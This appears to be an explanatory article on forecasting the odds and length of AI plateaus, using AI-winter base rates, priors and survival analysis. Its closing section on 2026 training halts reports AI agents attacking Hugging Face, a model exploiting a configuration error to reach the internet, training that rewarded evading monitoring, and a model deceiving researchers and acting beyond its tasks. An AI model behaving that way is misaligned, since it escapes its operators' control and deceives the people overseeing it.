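# Forecasting the probability and duration of AI plateaus

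## What counts as a plateau

An AI plateau is a period in which AI capability or use grows far more slowly than before or stops growing. Forecasting one means estimating the chance that it begins within a given span of years and how long it would last. There are two precedents, known as "AI winters", when funding for AI and interest in it fell for years. Historians usually date them to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993.

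Nobody can say how likely another plateau is without first defining "plateau". Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen can still publish very different probabilities if one counts a single slow quarter as a plateau and the other requires two slow years.

### Capability, deployment and two ways of slowing

Capability is what the best AI systems can do when tested, and deployment is how widely people and organisations use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that medical AI systems which match human diagnosticians in research settings often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training. Coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years. Capability could therefore stall while hospitals keep installing existing systems, or advance quickly while hospitals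 install very little. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* uses "plateau" for the first case, in which capabilities improve only marginally and most change comes from adopting what exists. A forecast of flat sales would be about deployment, not a plateau in this sense.

A plateau can also be either a stall, where growth is near zero, or a slowdown, where growth continues well below the earlier trend. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly high-income countries), offers a historical parallel for each. Its example of a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply above that speed. Its example of a slowdown is antibiotic discovery, which had a golden era from the 1940s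 to the 1960s and then slowed as researchers used up the easy finds. Growth during a slowdown can still be large. A capability that used to double every few months and now doubles every two years still grows 32-fold in a decade.

### Two measures of capability

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and then has each AI model attempt every task, around eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. In one common way of writing it,

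$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the system works for two hours, or that it succeeds at everything shorter. METR's 2025 measurements, on which Hobbs and colleagues draw, put the model GPT-5 at 137 minutes for 50% success and only 26 minutes for 80%. Forecasters usually state growth in the horizon as a doubling time, which METR put at about seven months since 2019, possibly less since 2024.

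The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score. The statistical method behind it estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and predicts the model's benchmark score from the gap between them. This puts easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, even though few models have taken all of them. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a 10% higher ECI does not mean that a model is 10% more capable. Growth on the ECI is measured in points per year, and "half the earlier growth" means half as many points per year.

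Combining benchmarks helps avoid false plateaus, which have occurred before because each benchmark has a highest possible score. As models approach that score, their results level off, however fast the models are improving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that its makers chose because language models did badly on them. Since 2023, AI systems have reached its ceiling. Anyone who followed only that benchmark would have seen progress stop, but the best score on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, rose from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

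The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the tasks used to measure it are limited. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the original suite as covering tasks from one second to 16 hours. If a model completes nearly all of them, the data can't show precisely where its success rate would fall to 50%. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January and expected to change it again. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed one model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", which reflects the limits of the suite as much as the model's ability. When scores level off near the top of any measure, that is weak evidence of a plateau unless scores on harder tests have levelled off too.

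### The four choices

Every plateau forecast needs a measure, a growth threshold, a minimum length and a forecast window, because if any of these is missing, the probability has no fixed meaning. An example of a question that states all four is "Will METR's 50% time horizon for the best model grow at less than half its 2024–2026 rate for at least 12 months, starting between January 2027 and December 2030?"

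Whether AI has plateaued depends on which capability is measured, because capabilities improve at different rates. Hobbs and colleagues, drawing on METR's data, list doubling times for task length of about 3 months for competition mathematics, 7 months for software engineering and 20 months for autonomous driving, where task length is the time a car drives without human intervention. If a plateau means progress slower than one doubling a year, driving has already plateaued and mathematics is far from doing so.

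**The growth threshold.** Take an invented case. A time horizon that doubled every 4 months now doubles every 12. Growth has dropped from three doublings a year to one, or from an eightfold to a twofold annual increase. Whether this is a plateau depends on the threshold:

| Growth counts as a plateau if it is | Cut-off, in doublings a year | Verdict at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| below half the recent rate (a doubling every 4 months) | 1.5 | plateau (a slowdown) |
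| below half the long-run rate (a doubling every 7 months) | 0.86 | no plateau |
| below a quarter of the recent rate | 0.75 | no plateau |
| zero | 0 | no plateau |

The rows for the recent and the long-run rate both set the threshold at half, but they disagree because they measure the fall from different starting rates. The seven-month figure is METR's observed trend since 2019, while the 4-month and 12-month figures are made up for the illustration. The result also depends on the units. If the horizon's doubling time rose only from 4 months to 6, it would go from three doublings a year to two. That is two thirds of the earlier rate, so it would not count as a plateau at a threshold of half. But annual percentage growth would fall from 700% to 300%, which is less than half, so by that measure it would count. Doublings per year are the safer unit for anything that grows exponentially.

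**The minimum length.** A definition of a plateau must also say how long the slowdown has to last. In the same case, a horizon that doubles every 12 months grows by 19% over 3 months, and one that doubles every 4 months grows by 68%. METR (2026) gives the measure's historical error as a factor of about two in each direction, somewhat less when comparing models with one another. The data can therefore hardly distinguish the two rates over 3 months, and a 3-month minimum would mostly pick up the gap between one major model release and the next. Over 24 months, the same rates give a 4-fold and a 64-fold increase, a difference too large for any plausible measurement error to hide. A forecast with a 24-month minimum is about a lasting change in the rate of progress, which should be much rarer than a 3-month slowdown.

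The **forecast window** is the span of dates the forecast covers. The forecast also has to specify whether a plateau only needs to start before the window closes or must reach its minimum length by then. Asking whether a plateau will be under way on 31 December 2030 is a different question, since a plateau that began in 2027 and ended in 2029 would not count.

### Onset rate, ending rate and stationarity

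Forecasters mostly use two rates to turn a definition of a plateau into a probability. The onset rate is the chance per unit of time that a plateau begins, given that none is under way. The ending rate is the chance per unit of time that a plateau ends, given that it has lasted until now. Suppose, for example, that a working lift has a constant 2% chance of breaking down each month (the onset rate), and a broken one has a constant 25% chance of being repaired each day (the ending rate). The chance of at least one breakdown in a year is then 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, and the average outage lasts four days.

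The ending rate can change as a plateau continues. For example, if a lift has been out for two weeks, the repair firm is probably waiting for a part, so the chance of a repair today is lower than on the first day.

Stationarity is the assumption that the process behind a lift's breakdowns and repairs will be the same next year as it was last year. It fails if the lift is wearing out or the landlord hires a better repair firm. A long record of past outages does not correct for either change.

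The onset rate of AI plateaus is normally given per year, and it depends on the definition of a plateau. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that slow spells lasting at least 3 months begin at a rate of 20% a year, and that after the first 3 months a spell has a 5% chance of ending each month. About 34% of these spells (0.95²¹) last at least 24 months, so plateaus with a 24-month minimum begin at a rate of about 6.8% a year.

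The same assumptions about AI progress give different probabilities depending on a plateau's minimum length and whether it must reach that length inside the forecast window. If the window runs from January 2027 to December 2030 and the plateau must reach its minimum length inside it, a 3-month plateau can start at any point in the first 45 months, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.8³·⁷⁵, or about 57%. A 24-month plateau has to start in the first 24 months, and its probability is about 13%. If the 24-month plateau only has to start inside the window, its probability rises to about 25%.

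### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD working paper is the most detailed public attempt to describe different rates of AI progress to 2030. Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenario classes and give each an illustrative path for the time horizon. The figures for software tasks at 50% success start from the 137 minutes observed in 2025. A "day" in these figures means 24 hours of human working time.

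| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | levels off at double its 2025 value | 4 hours | speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | antibiotic discovery |
| Progress continues | doubles at the observed rate | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
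| Progress accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time | over a month | cost of DNA sequencing |

The paper lists several possible causes of a stall. Bigger models or more training in step-by-step reasoning might stop producing gains. Developers might run into limits on computing power or data, and investment might drop sharply. Public caution or government policy could also halt development, intentionally or not. In each case, a stall also requires that no new idea on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrives in time to restart progress. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, judging by past progress, some useful innovations are likely by 2030, and that even disappointing returns to scale would probably still bring incremental improvement. These are much stronger objections to a complete stop than to a slowdown.

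The paper calls all four scenarios plausible and assigns no probabilities. The experts consulted for it mostly expected something in line with "slows" or "continues", but they had low confidence in their predictions, and some thought a halt plausible. Omitting probabilities is defensible in a planning exercise, but it leaves a forecaster with little to use, because "plausible" could mean a 3% chance or a 40% one. The evidence also stops at October 2025. METR's May 2026 entry of at least 16 hours is well past the four hours at which the stall scenario levels off. A stall is still possible, but it would have to start from a higher level.

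A scenario defined by the level of capability in 2030 also doesn't reliably show whether a plateau occurred before then. With a first doubling of seven months, the "slows" path has doubling times of roughly 7, 9, 12 and 15 months. A forecaster who counts growth below half its original rate as a plateau would see none until the fourth doubling, which starts about 28 months in. A horizon that doubled every seven months from late 2025 until mid-2028 and then stopped growing would also be about two days in 2030. The paper allows for rapid progress followed by a plateau.

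Bengio and colleagues reproduced the OECD's four scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report* as its main picture of capabilities by 2030. They found little expert consensus on which path is most likely, and added that computing power, algorithms and data could all keep growing exponentially until about 2030 if investment holds up. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses three categories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate category for a stall. Its "slowed" category would have to cover both the OECD's stall and its slowdown, so the same forecaster should give it a higher probability than either one alone.

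## Estimating how often plateaus begin

Forecasters usually estimate an onset rate by counting how often plateaus have begun before. They choose a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to base a rate on, and count the onsets in it. They then count the years in which a plateau could have begun, leaving out years already inside one. Dividing onsets by years gives the rate, and a formula converts it into a probability for the forecast window.

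For AI, the obvious reference class is the two AI winters. The field dates from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which gives 70 years of history up to 2026. The winters are conventionally dated 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, so 58 of those years fell outside a winter. Two onsets in 58 years is a rate of about 3.4% a year. Historians disagree about most of these inputs.

### What happened in the two winters

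The AI winter of the 1970s was mainly a loss of government funding. US funding for machine translation had largely ended after 1966, when a scientific panel called ALPAC published a damning report on the field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which is usually blamed for a collapse in British support. Meanwhile, Congress restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use, which affected AI because one Pentagon agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for most American AI research.

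It is unclear how far American AI funding fell in the 1970s. According to an account in Technology's Stories, ARPA (later DARPA) began cutting AI funding at the start of the decade. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that the agency's funding for the main university laboratories hardly fell, though it demanded more reports and more tangible results, and moved funds out of robotics. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM. He notes that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. This growth is good evidence that interest in AI was spreading, but little evidence about funding, and Haigh accepts that any cuts at DARPA would have hurt the elite laboratories most.

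The AI winter of the late 1980s followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that applied hundreds of if-then rules that engineers had collected from specialists. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The systems were unreliable in cases their rules barely covered, and they were expensive to keep up to date. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh reports that the computer maker DEC, which had the most famous expert systems, had 59 technical staff maintaining them by 1989. Few companies could afford that. Cheaper general-purpose workstations also destroyed the market for the specialised computers that ran much AI software. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its project to build a self-driving military vehicle.

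Almost everyone agrees that this winter happened, but its dates depend on the measure. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024). But US federal funding for AI was still growing in 1988. It rose from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Excluding DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, it fell slightly from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988. Senator dates the end of the winter to the mid-1990s, while Haigh describes a two-decade slump.

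It is also unclear whether either winter was worldwide. Haigh notes that English-language histories treat AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project, and that South Korean AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

A bigger problem for forecasters is that the winters were declines in funding and interest, not in capability. Some branches of AI kept improving through them. According to the National Research Council, the speech-recognition company Dragon Systems demonstrated a continuous-speech program with a 5,000-word vocabulary in 1990 and launched one with 23,000 words in 1997. A rate estimated from the winters therefore measures how often funding and interest collapse. It applies to capability only if such a collapse slows progress in capability, and it misses any plateau that begins while funding continues.

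### From a count to a probability

The standard model for rare events is the Poisson model. It assumes that onsets occur at a constant rate *λ* per year, and that the time since the last one makes no difference. The chance of no onset in the next *h* years is then

$$P(\text{no onset in } h \text{ years} \mid \lambda) = e^{-\lambda h}$$

With *λ* = 2/58, or 3.4% per year, the chance of at least one onset in five years is 16%. But this calculation treats 3.4% as the true rate, when two onsets could easily have come from a true rate of 2% or 6%. The method also fails for events that have never happened, because it estimates their rate as zero.

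Laplace's rule of succession gives a nonzero probability even to an event that has never happened. After *S* successes in *T* trials, it estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2), as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure. The rule follows from a uniform prior, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before looking at the data. If each of the 58 years is a trial and each of the two onsets is a success, the chance of an onset is 3/60, or 5%, in the next year, and the chance of at least one in the next five years is about 22%.

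However, Laplace's rule requires dividing time into trials, and the length of a trial affects the answer. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of an imaginary region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is a single trial, the rule gives a 67% chance that the next decade will also have no earthquake. If each year is a trial, the chance is 52%. The evidence is the same, but the rule starts from a 50% chance of an earthquake per trial, and 50% per year is a much higher rate than 50% per decade.

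Sevilla and Erdil propose putting the prior on the rate *λ* instead. They start with a prior proportional to 1/*λ*, which stays the same whether time is measured in days or decades. After *n* onsets in *T* years, the chance of no onset in the next *h* years is then (*T*/(*T* + *h*))ⁿ. When *n* is zero, this formula gives an onset zero probability, so they recommend adding one virtual onset, which raises the exponent to *n* + 1.

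The Jeffreys prior is a compromise between these. For a Poisson rate it is proportional to 1/√*λ*, which has the same effect as adding half a virtual onset to the data. Statisticians like it because, unlike the uniform prior, it gives the same answer however the forecaster describes the unknown quantity, for example as a rate per year or as an average gap between onsets. A comment on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a uniform prior treats probability as the natural scale, though odds or log-odds would do as well.

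To get the formula, multiply the prior by the likelihood of *n* onsets in *T* years, which is proportional to *λ*ⁿe^(−*λT*). Averaging e^(−*λh*) over the resulting distribution for *λ* gives

$$P(\text{no onset in } h \text{ years}) = \left(\frac{T}{T+h}\right)^{n+0.5}$$

AI winters began twice in 58 years (*n* = 2, *T* = 58), and the forecast window is five years (*h* = 5). The chance of no onset in that window is (58/63)^2.5, or 0.81, so **the chance that a new winter begins within five years is about 19%**. Exponents of 2 and 3, which Sevilla and Erdil discuss, give 15% and 22%. The two onsets and the 58 years are observed, if one accepts the conventional dates, but the window and the prior are choices.

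Sevilla and Erdil point out that if a record starts at the first known event, that event gives no information about the rate, because a record chosen this way always contains it. A forecaster who starts in 1974 should therefore count only the 1987 onset, in 40 non-winter years, which gives 16%.

### How the start date and the unit of time move the answer

Tom Davidson has worked through these choices for a different question, when someone will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what humans can. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains his method, semi-informative priors. The method starts from a failure of Laplace's rule, which, with no data, would have given the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

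Davidson replaces the uniform prior with four choices that people can debate separately: the start date, the definition of a trial, the probability of success in the first trial, and the number of virtual successes. He bases the first-trial probability on historical examples, such as mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the initial chance is 1 in 100, 100 failed trials reduce it to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

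Davidson found that the first-trial probability matters most. Epoch AI reports that his central estimate for AGI by 2036 also depends heavily on how a trial is defined. The estimate is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% increase in the total years of work by researchers, and 15% if it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Research effort and computing power have been growing quickly, so a few future years can contain as many 1% increases as several past decades.

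Anyone forecasting plateaus also has to choose between calendar years and research effort as the unit. Calendar years are sensible if plateaus come from swings in budgets and politics, but research effort is better if they come from researchers exhausting what an approach can do, as arguably happened with expert systems. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that total research effort doubled 12 times during the 58 non-winter years and will double twice more in the next five. With doublings as the unit, *T* is 12 and *h* is 2, and the same two onsets give a probability of 32%, compared with 19% using calendar years.

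The start date matters less as long as both winters remain in the record. AI became a large, publicly funded field only in 1962, when ARPA opened its computing office. Starting the count in that year leaves 52 non-winter years and gives an estimate of 21%. Davidson similarly found that very early start dates made little difference once he gave less weight to years with fewer people or less economic growth.

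Starting the record in 2012, when neural networks made their breakthrough in computer vision, removes both winters and leaves no onsets in 14 years. The Jeffreys prior then gives 14%, while a prior of one full virtual onset gives 26%. Both estimates depend mostly on the prior, so a short record without a winter isn't enough to show that the rate has fallen since 1993.

Epoch AI also lists weaknesses that Davidson sees in his own method. It assumes a constant chance of success in each trial, and it leaves out direct evidence, such as how close current systems are to AGI. The 19% estimate shares both weaknesses. It doesn't include observable evidence about AI investment, chips or data in 2026, so forecasters should treat it as a starting point and adjust it up or down using that evidence.

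### Pooling AI with other technologies

Economists who study rare disasters also have few cases, so they pool data from many countries. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) found 60 falls of at least 15% in GDP per person across 35 countries over a hundred years, a rate of about 1.7% per country per year. The average country had fewer than two, so its history alone would have been nearly useless for estimating the rate. The pooled record is less informative than 3,500 independent country-years would be, because many of the falls happened together, in the world wars and the Great Depression.

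The equivalent for AI would be to pool it with technologies such as aircraft, batteries and computer chips. Each technology would need a performance measure going back decades, and plateaus would have to be defined by the same growth threshold and minimum length in every case. The sample would also have to include technologies that never stalled. The OECD's scenario paper uses passenger aircraft and antibiotics as historical parallels because they slowed down, so a sample of such examples would make plateaus look far too common. As with Barro's countries, technologies that stall in the same recession shouldn't count as fully separate cases.

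Even a perfect count would not settle how relevant aircraft are to AI. Forecasters can use virtual onsets to express their view on this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a survey of 2,000 technology-years includes 40 onsets, a rate of 2% a year. A forecaster who thinks the comparison is loose might give the survey the weight of one onset in 50 years. If this replaces the Jeffreys prior, adding the two winters gives three onsets in 108 years and a five-year probability of 13%. A forecaster who gives the survey ten times that weight gets 10%, and the history of AI hardly affects the result.

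### A wider count within AI

Widening the reference class within AI is easier. An archived copy of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* lists smaller episodes alongside the two major winters. Three of them began before 1973: the failure of machine translation in 1966, the abandonment of neural networks in 1970, and DARPA's frustration with a speech-understanding programme from 1971. The entries for 1973 and 1973–74, on the Lighthill report and cutbacks at DARPA, belong to the start of the first major winter, so counting them separately would count one event several times. Adding the three earlier episodes to the two winters gives five onsets.

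The table applies the Jeffreys formula to this count and some of the alternatives. The calculation for Haigh's version assumes that his two-decade slump ran from 1987 to 2007.

| Reference class | Onsets | Years at risk | Chance of an onset within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two winters, conventional dates | 2 | 58 | 19% |
| Only the winter of the late 1980s, lasting two decades | 1 | 50 | 13% |
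| No winters, starting in 2012 | 0 | 14 | 14% |
| Two winters and three smaller episodes | 5 | 58 | 37% |

The 37% from the wider class is nearly double the original estimate, but it is the chance that some branch of AI suffers a serious setback, which is more likely than a setback for the whole field. For example, when funding for machine translation dried up in 1966, ARPA was still paying generously for other AI research. Three of the wider class's five onsets also fall within six years, which fits poorly with a model that assumes a constant rate. For a forecast about AI as a whole, the narrow class is the better match, despite having fewer cases.

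### What two cases can rule out

Two cases leave a lot of uncertainty about the onset rate. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 11% a year, or from one onset every 140 years to one every nine. The corresponding probabilities of an onset within five years are 3.5% and 42%. The interval is too narrow if the dates are wrong or the rate has not been constant.

The historical record is evidence against a high onset rate. If a winter began on average once every five non-winter years, there should have been about 12 by now, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be below 1 in 1,000. For a new winter within five years to be more likely than not, the onset rate would have to be above about 14% a year, and the Jeffreys calculation puts the chance of a rate that high below 1%. Someone who expects a winter by 2031 may be right, but they need evidence about current conditions,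 because the historical frequency doesn't support that forecast.

A five-year chance below 1% implies a rate of less than about 0.2% a year. At such a rate, the chance of two or more winters in 58 years would also be under 1%. This argument is weaker than the one against high rates because it depends on the disputed winter of the 1970s. If Haigh is right that there was only one winter, the interval becomes 0.2% to 9% a year, and the five-year probability at its lower end falls to about 1%.

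## Estimating how long plateaus last

A plateau's remaining length depends on the ending rate. Forecasters can estimate this rate with survival analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death, a machine failure or finding a job (Rudebusch 2016, *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*). For an AI plateau, the event is growth returning above the threshold used to define the plateau.

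### The survival curve and unfinished cases

The survival curve, *S*(*t*), is the share of plateaus that last longer than *t*. It starts at 100% and never rises. The hazard is the rate at which plateaus still under way end, and each can be calculated from the other. If 100 plateaus begin and 20% of those still under way end each month, 80 outlast the first month, 64 the second and about 51 the third.

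An average length can hide a lot of variation in the ending rate. Rudebusch illustrates this with the death rate of American men. A 50-year-old has a 0.5% chance of dying within a year, while a 90-year-old has a 17% chance, so a single average rate would be badly wrong for both.

Most datasets of plateaus include some that had not ended when the data were collected. Suppose three plateaus ended after 1, 3 and 6 months, and two others were still going after 2 and 4 months. Dropping the two unfinished, or censored, plateaus would bias the estimated duration downwards, because long plateaus are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating them as if they had ended on the day of collection would also bias it downwards.

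The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each unfinished case for as long as someone was observing it. The curve drops only when a case ends. At each such time *tᵢ*, the forecaster counts the cases that end (*dᵢ*) and the cases still under observation just before (*nᵢ*), and multiplies:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

For the five invented pauses, this gives:

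| Time of ending | Pauses under observation just before | Share that continue | Survival curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 3 months | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 6 months | 1 | 0 | 0% |

An estimated 53% of pauses outlast three months. Dropping the censored cases would give 33%, and treating them as ended would give 40%. The drop to zero at six months depends on a single pause, and the far end of a Kaplan–Meier curve is often this unreliable. The method also assumes that the reason observation stopped is unrelated to how much longer the pause would have lasted. That would be false if, for example, companies stopped publishing updates on pauses that were going badly.

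### Does age make an ending more likely?

If the rate at which plateaus end doesn't depend on their age, a plateau in its fifth year has the same expected time left as one that began yesterday. The survival curve is then exponential, *S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*μ*), where *μ* is the mean length. But the rate could rise with age, perhaps because pressure to fix the underlying problem builds. It could also fall, if plateaus with easily solved causes end early and only the hard ones remain.

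The Weibull formula covers all these possibilities with one extra number, *α*. The ending rate at age *t* is

$$\lambda \alpha t^{\alpha - 1}$$

which is constant if *α* is 1, rises if *α* is larger and falls if it is smaller.

Business cycles are a good place to test for ageing because the US record of expansions and recessions goes back to 1854. *A Nonparametric Investigation of Duration Dependence in the American Business Cycle* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 1990) tested whether an expansion or a contraction becomes more likely to end as it gets older, with the null hypothesis that it doesn't. *Further Evidence on Business-Cycle Duration Dependence* (Diebold, Rudebusch and Sichel, 1993) repeated the test with a more flexible formula than the Weibull, whose ending rate cannot rise and then fall, and added pre-war data from France, Germany and Britain.

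Contractions are the closer parallel to plateaus. The 21 American contractions between 1854 and 1938 lasted 21 months on average, and Diebold and colleagues found no clear sign, there or in the three European countries, that a contraction's age affected its chance of ending. The nine American contractions in the post-war data averaged only 11 months, and their estimated chance of ending in a given month did rise with age, from 7% to 29% within a year. Nine is a small sample, but if the true rate were constant, a trend this strong would appear by chance only about 3% of the time.

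Expansions changed in the opposite direction. Before the war, they became more likely to end as they aged in all four countries. In the post-war American data, age made no detectable difference. When Rudebusch updated the analysis in 2016, a 50-month-old expansion had about a 2% chance of ending in the next month and a 23% chance of ending in the next year, and the chances were practically the same at 80 months. He credits much of the change to governments beginning to actively manage the economy, which prolonged expansions and cut recessions short. The effect of age changed within a single country, which is worrying for anyone forecasting plateaus, because even a well-measured pattern from older cases might not apply to the next one.

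If a plateau must last at least 12 or 24 months to count, estimates of how long plateaus last need to correct for that minimum. Economists studying recessions make the same correction. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, is very unlikely to count a contraction shorter than six months, so no contraction in the data ends in its first few months. This makes the ending rate appear to rise with age. Diebold and colleagues therefore subtracted a minimum from every length before estimating anything.

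They also had to handle an unfinished case, a post-war expansion that was still going after 90 months. If expansions end at a constant rate, the estimated rate is the number of endings divided by the total time observed, so an unfinished expansion adds time but no ending. After they subtracted the seven-month minimum from each expansion, the data had 8 endings in 384 months, or 2.1% a month. Leaving out the unfinished expansion would have raised the estimate to 2.7%.

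### What two winters can establish

Such a test can't be run on the AI winters because, by the conventional dates, there were only two, and each lasted six years. Fitting the Weibull formula to two identical lengths pushes *α* towards infinity, which would mean that every winter ends after exactly six years. Forecasters therefore have to assume a shape, and a constant ending rate is the simplest choice.

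If winters end at a constant rate, 12 years of winter with two endings give an estimated mean length of 6 years. **The 95% interval for the mean runs from about 2 to 50 years.** If the true mean were 2.2 years, two winters would have only a 2.5% chance of totaling 12 years or more. If it were 50 years, they would have only a 2.5% chance of totaling 12 years or less. The constant rate is an assumption. The dates are observed, although the start and end of a winter are hard to date exactly.

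If the mean is exactly 6 years, a new winter has a 19% chance of lasting more than ten years and a 43% chance of lasting more than five. These figures ignore the width of the interval. Sevilla and Erdil's prior for an unknown rate, used earlier for onsets, also works for endings. With two endings in 12 years of winter, it raises the chance of lasting more than ten years to (12/22)², or 30%, and the chance of lasting more than five to 50%. Uncertainty about the ending rate makes very long winters more likely because some plausible rates are very low.

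Setting a minimum length also raises the estimated ending rate. If a slump has to last two years to count as a winter, each winter contributes only four years in which it could have ended. The estimated rate after the second year is then one in four a year instead of one in six. If these rates are exact, a slump that has lasted two years has a 14% chance of lasting to ten, compared with 26% at the uncorrected rate.

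Disagreements about when the AI winters began and ended affect the estimate more than either adjustment does. Haigh's chronology, which has a single two-decade slump, gives a mean of 20 years and an interval from about 5 to nearly 800 years. As with onsets, the winters indicate how long capability plateaus last only if capability recovers when funding does.

### The halts of 2026

Because there have been so few AI winters, forecasters may want to use shorter interruptions as extra data. In 2026 AI companies halted the training or release of several models. Each halt affected only one company, and those that have ended lasted weeks, so none was itself a plateau. But a plateau that begins with an accident or a government order would look much like these halts in its first weeks, so their lengths are some guide to how often such episodes end quickly.

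The clearest dates are for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, US export controls applied on 12 June required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model, both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reports that the model became available again on 1 July, so the suspension lasted 19 days. Some subscribers had a reduced allowance for another week, and the model was not yet available through the large cloud providers.

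OpenAI's summer slowdown is harder to date. In July its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several halts that followed:

- Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
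- It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* puts the restart on 28 August.
- Many training and testing jobs involving Astra, a model with potentially dangerous hacking abilities, were also waiting to move to more secure systems.

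The post gives no start date for any of these, so even the two-week pause has a length but no place on the calendar.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which implies a start date of 20 September.

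Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that Anthropic suspended part of its riskier training for several weeks while it built a safeguard to keep training from rewarding models for evading monitoring. By 31 August most of the exercises had resumed, but some still needed human review or further updates. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a separate pause of "several weeks" in outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. The table omits that pause because it concerned testing.

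OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

| Halt in 2026 | Began | Ended | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, export controls | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days | ended |
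| OpenAI, training of models intended for release | no date published | no date published | 2 weeks | ended |
| OpenAI, largest planned training run | by 18 August | 28 August | at least 10 days | ended |
| Anthropic, most of the paused training exercises | no date published | by 31 August | several weeks | ended |
| Anthropic, remaining exercises | no date published | on hold on 31 August | at least several weeks | censored |
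| OpenAI, wider training pause | 20 September | 1 October | 11 days | ended |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, release | October (planned release) | no release date | unknown | censored |

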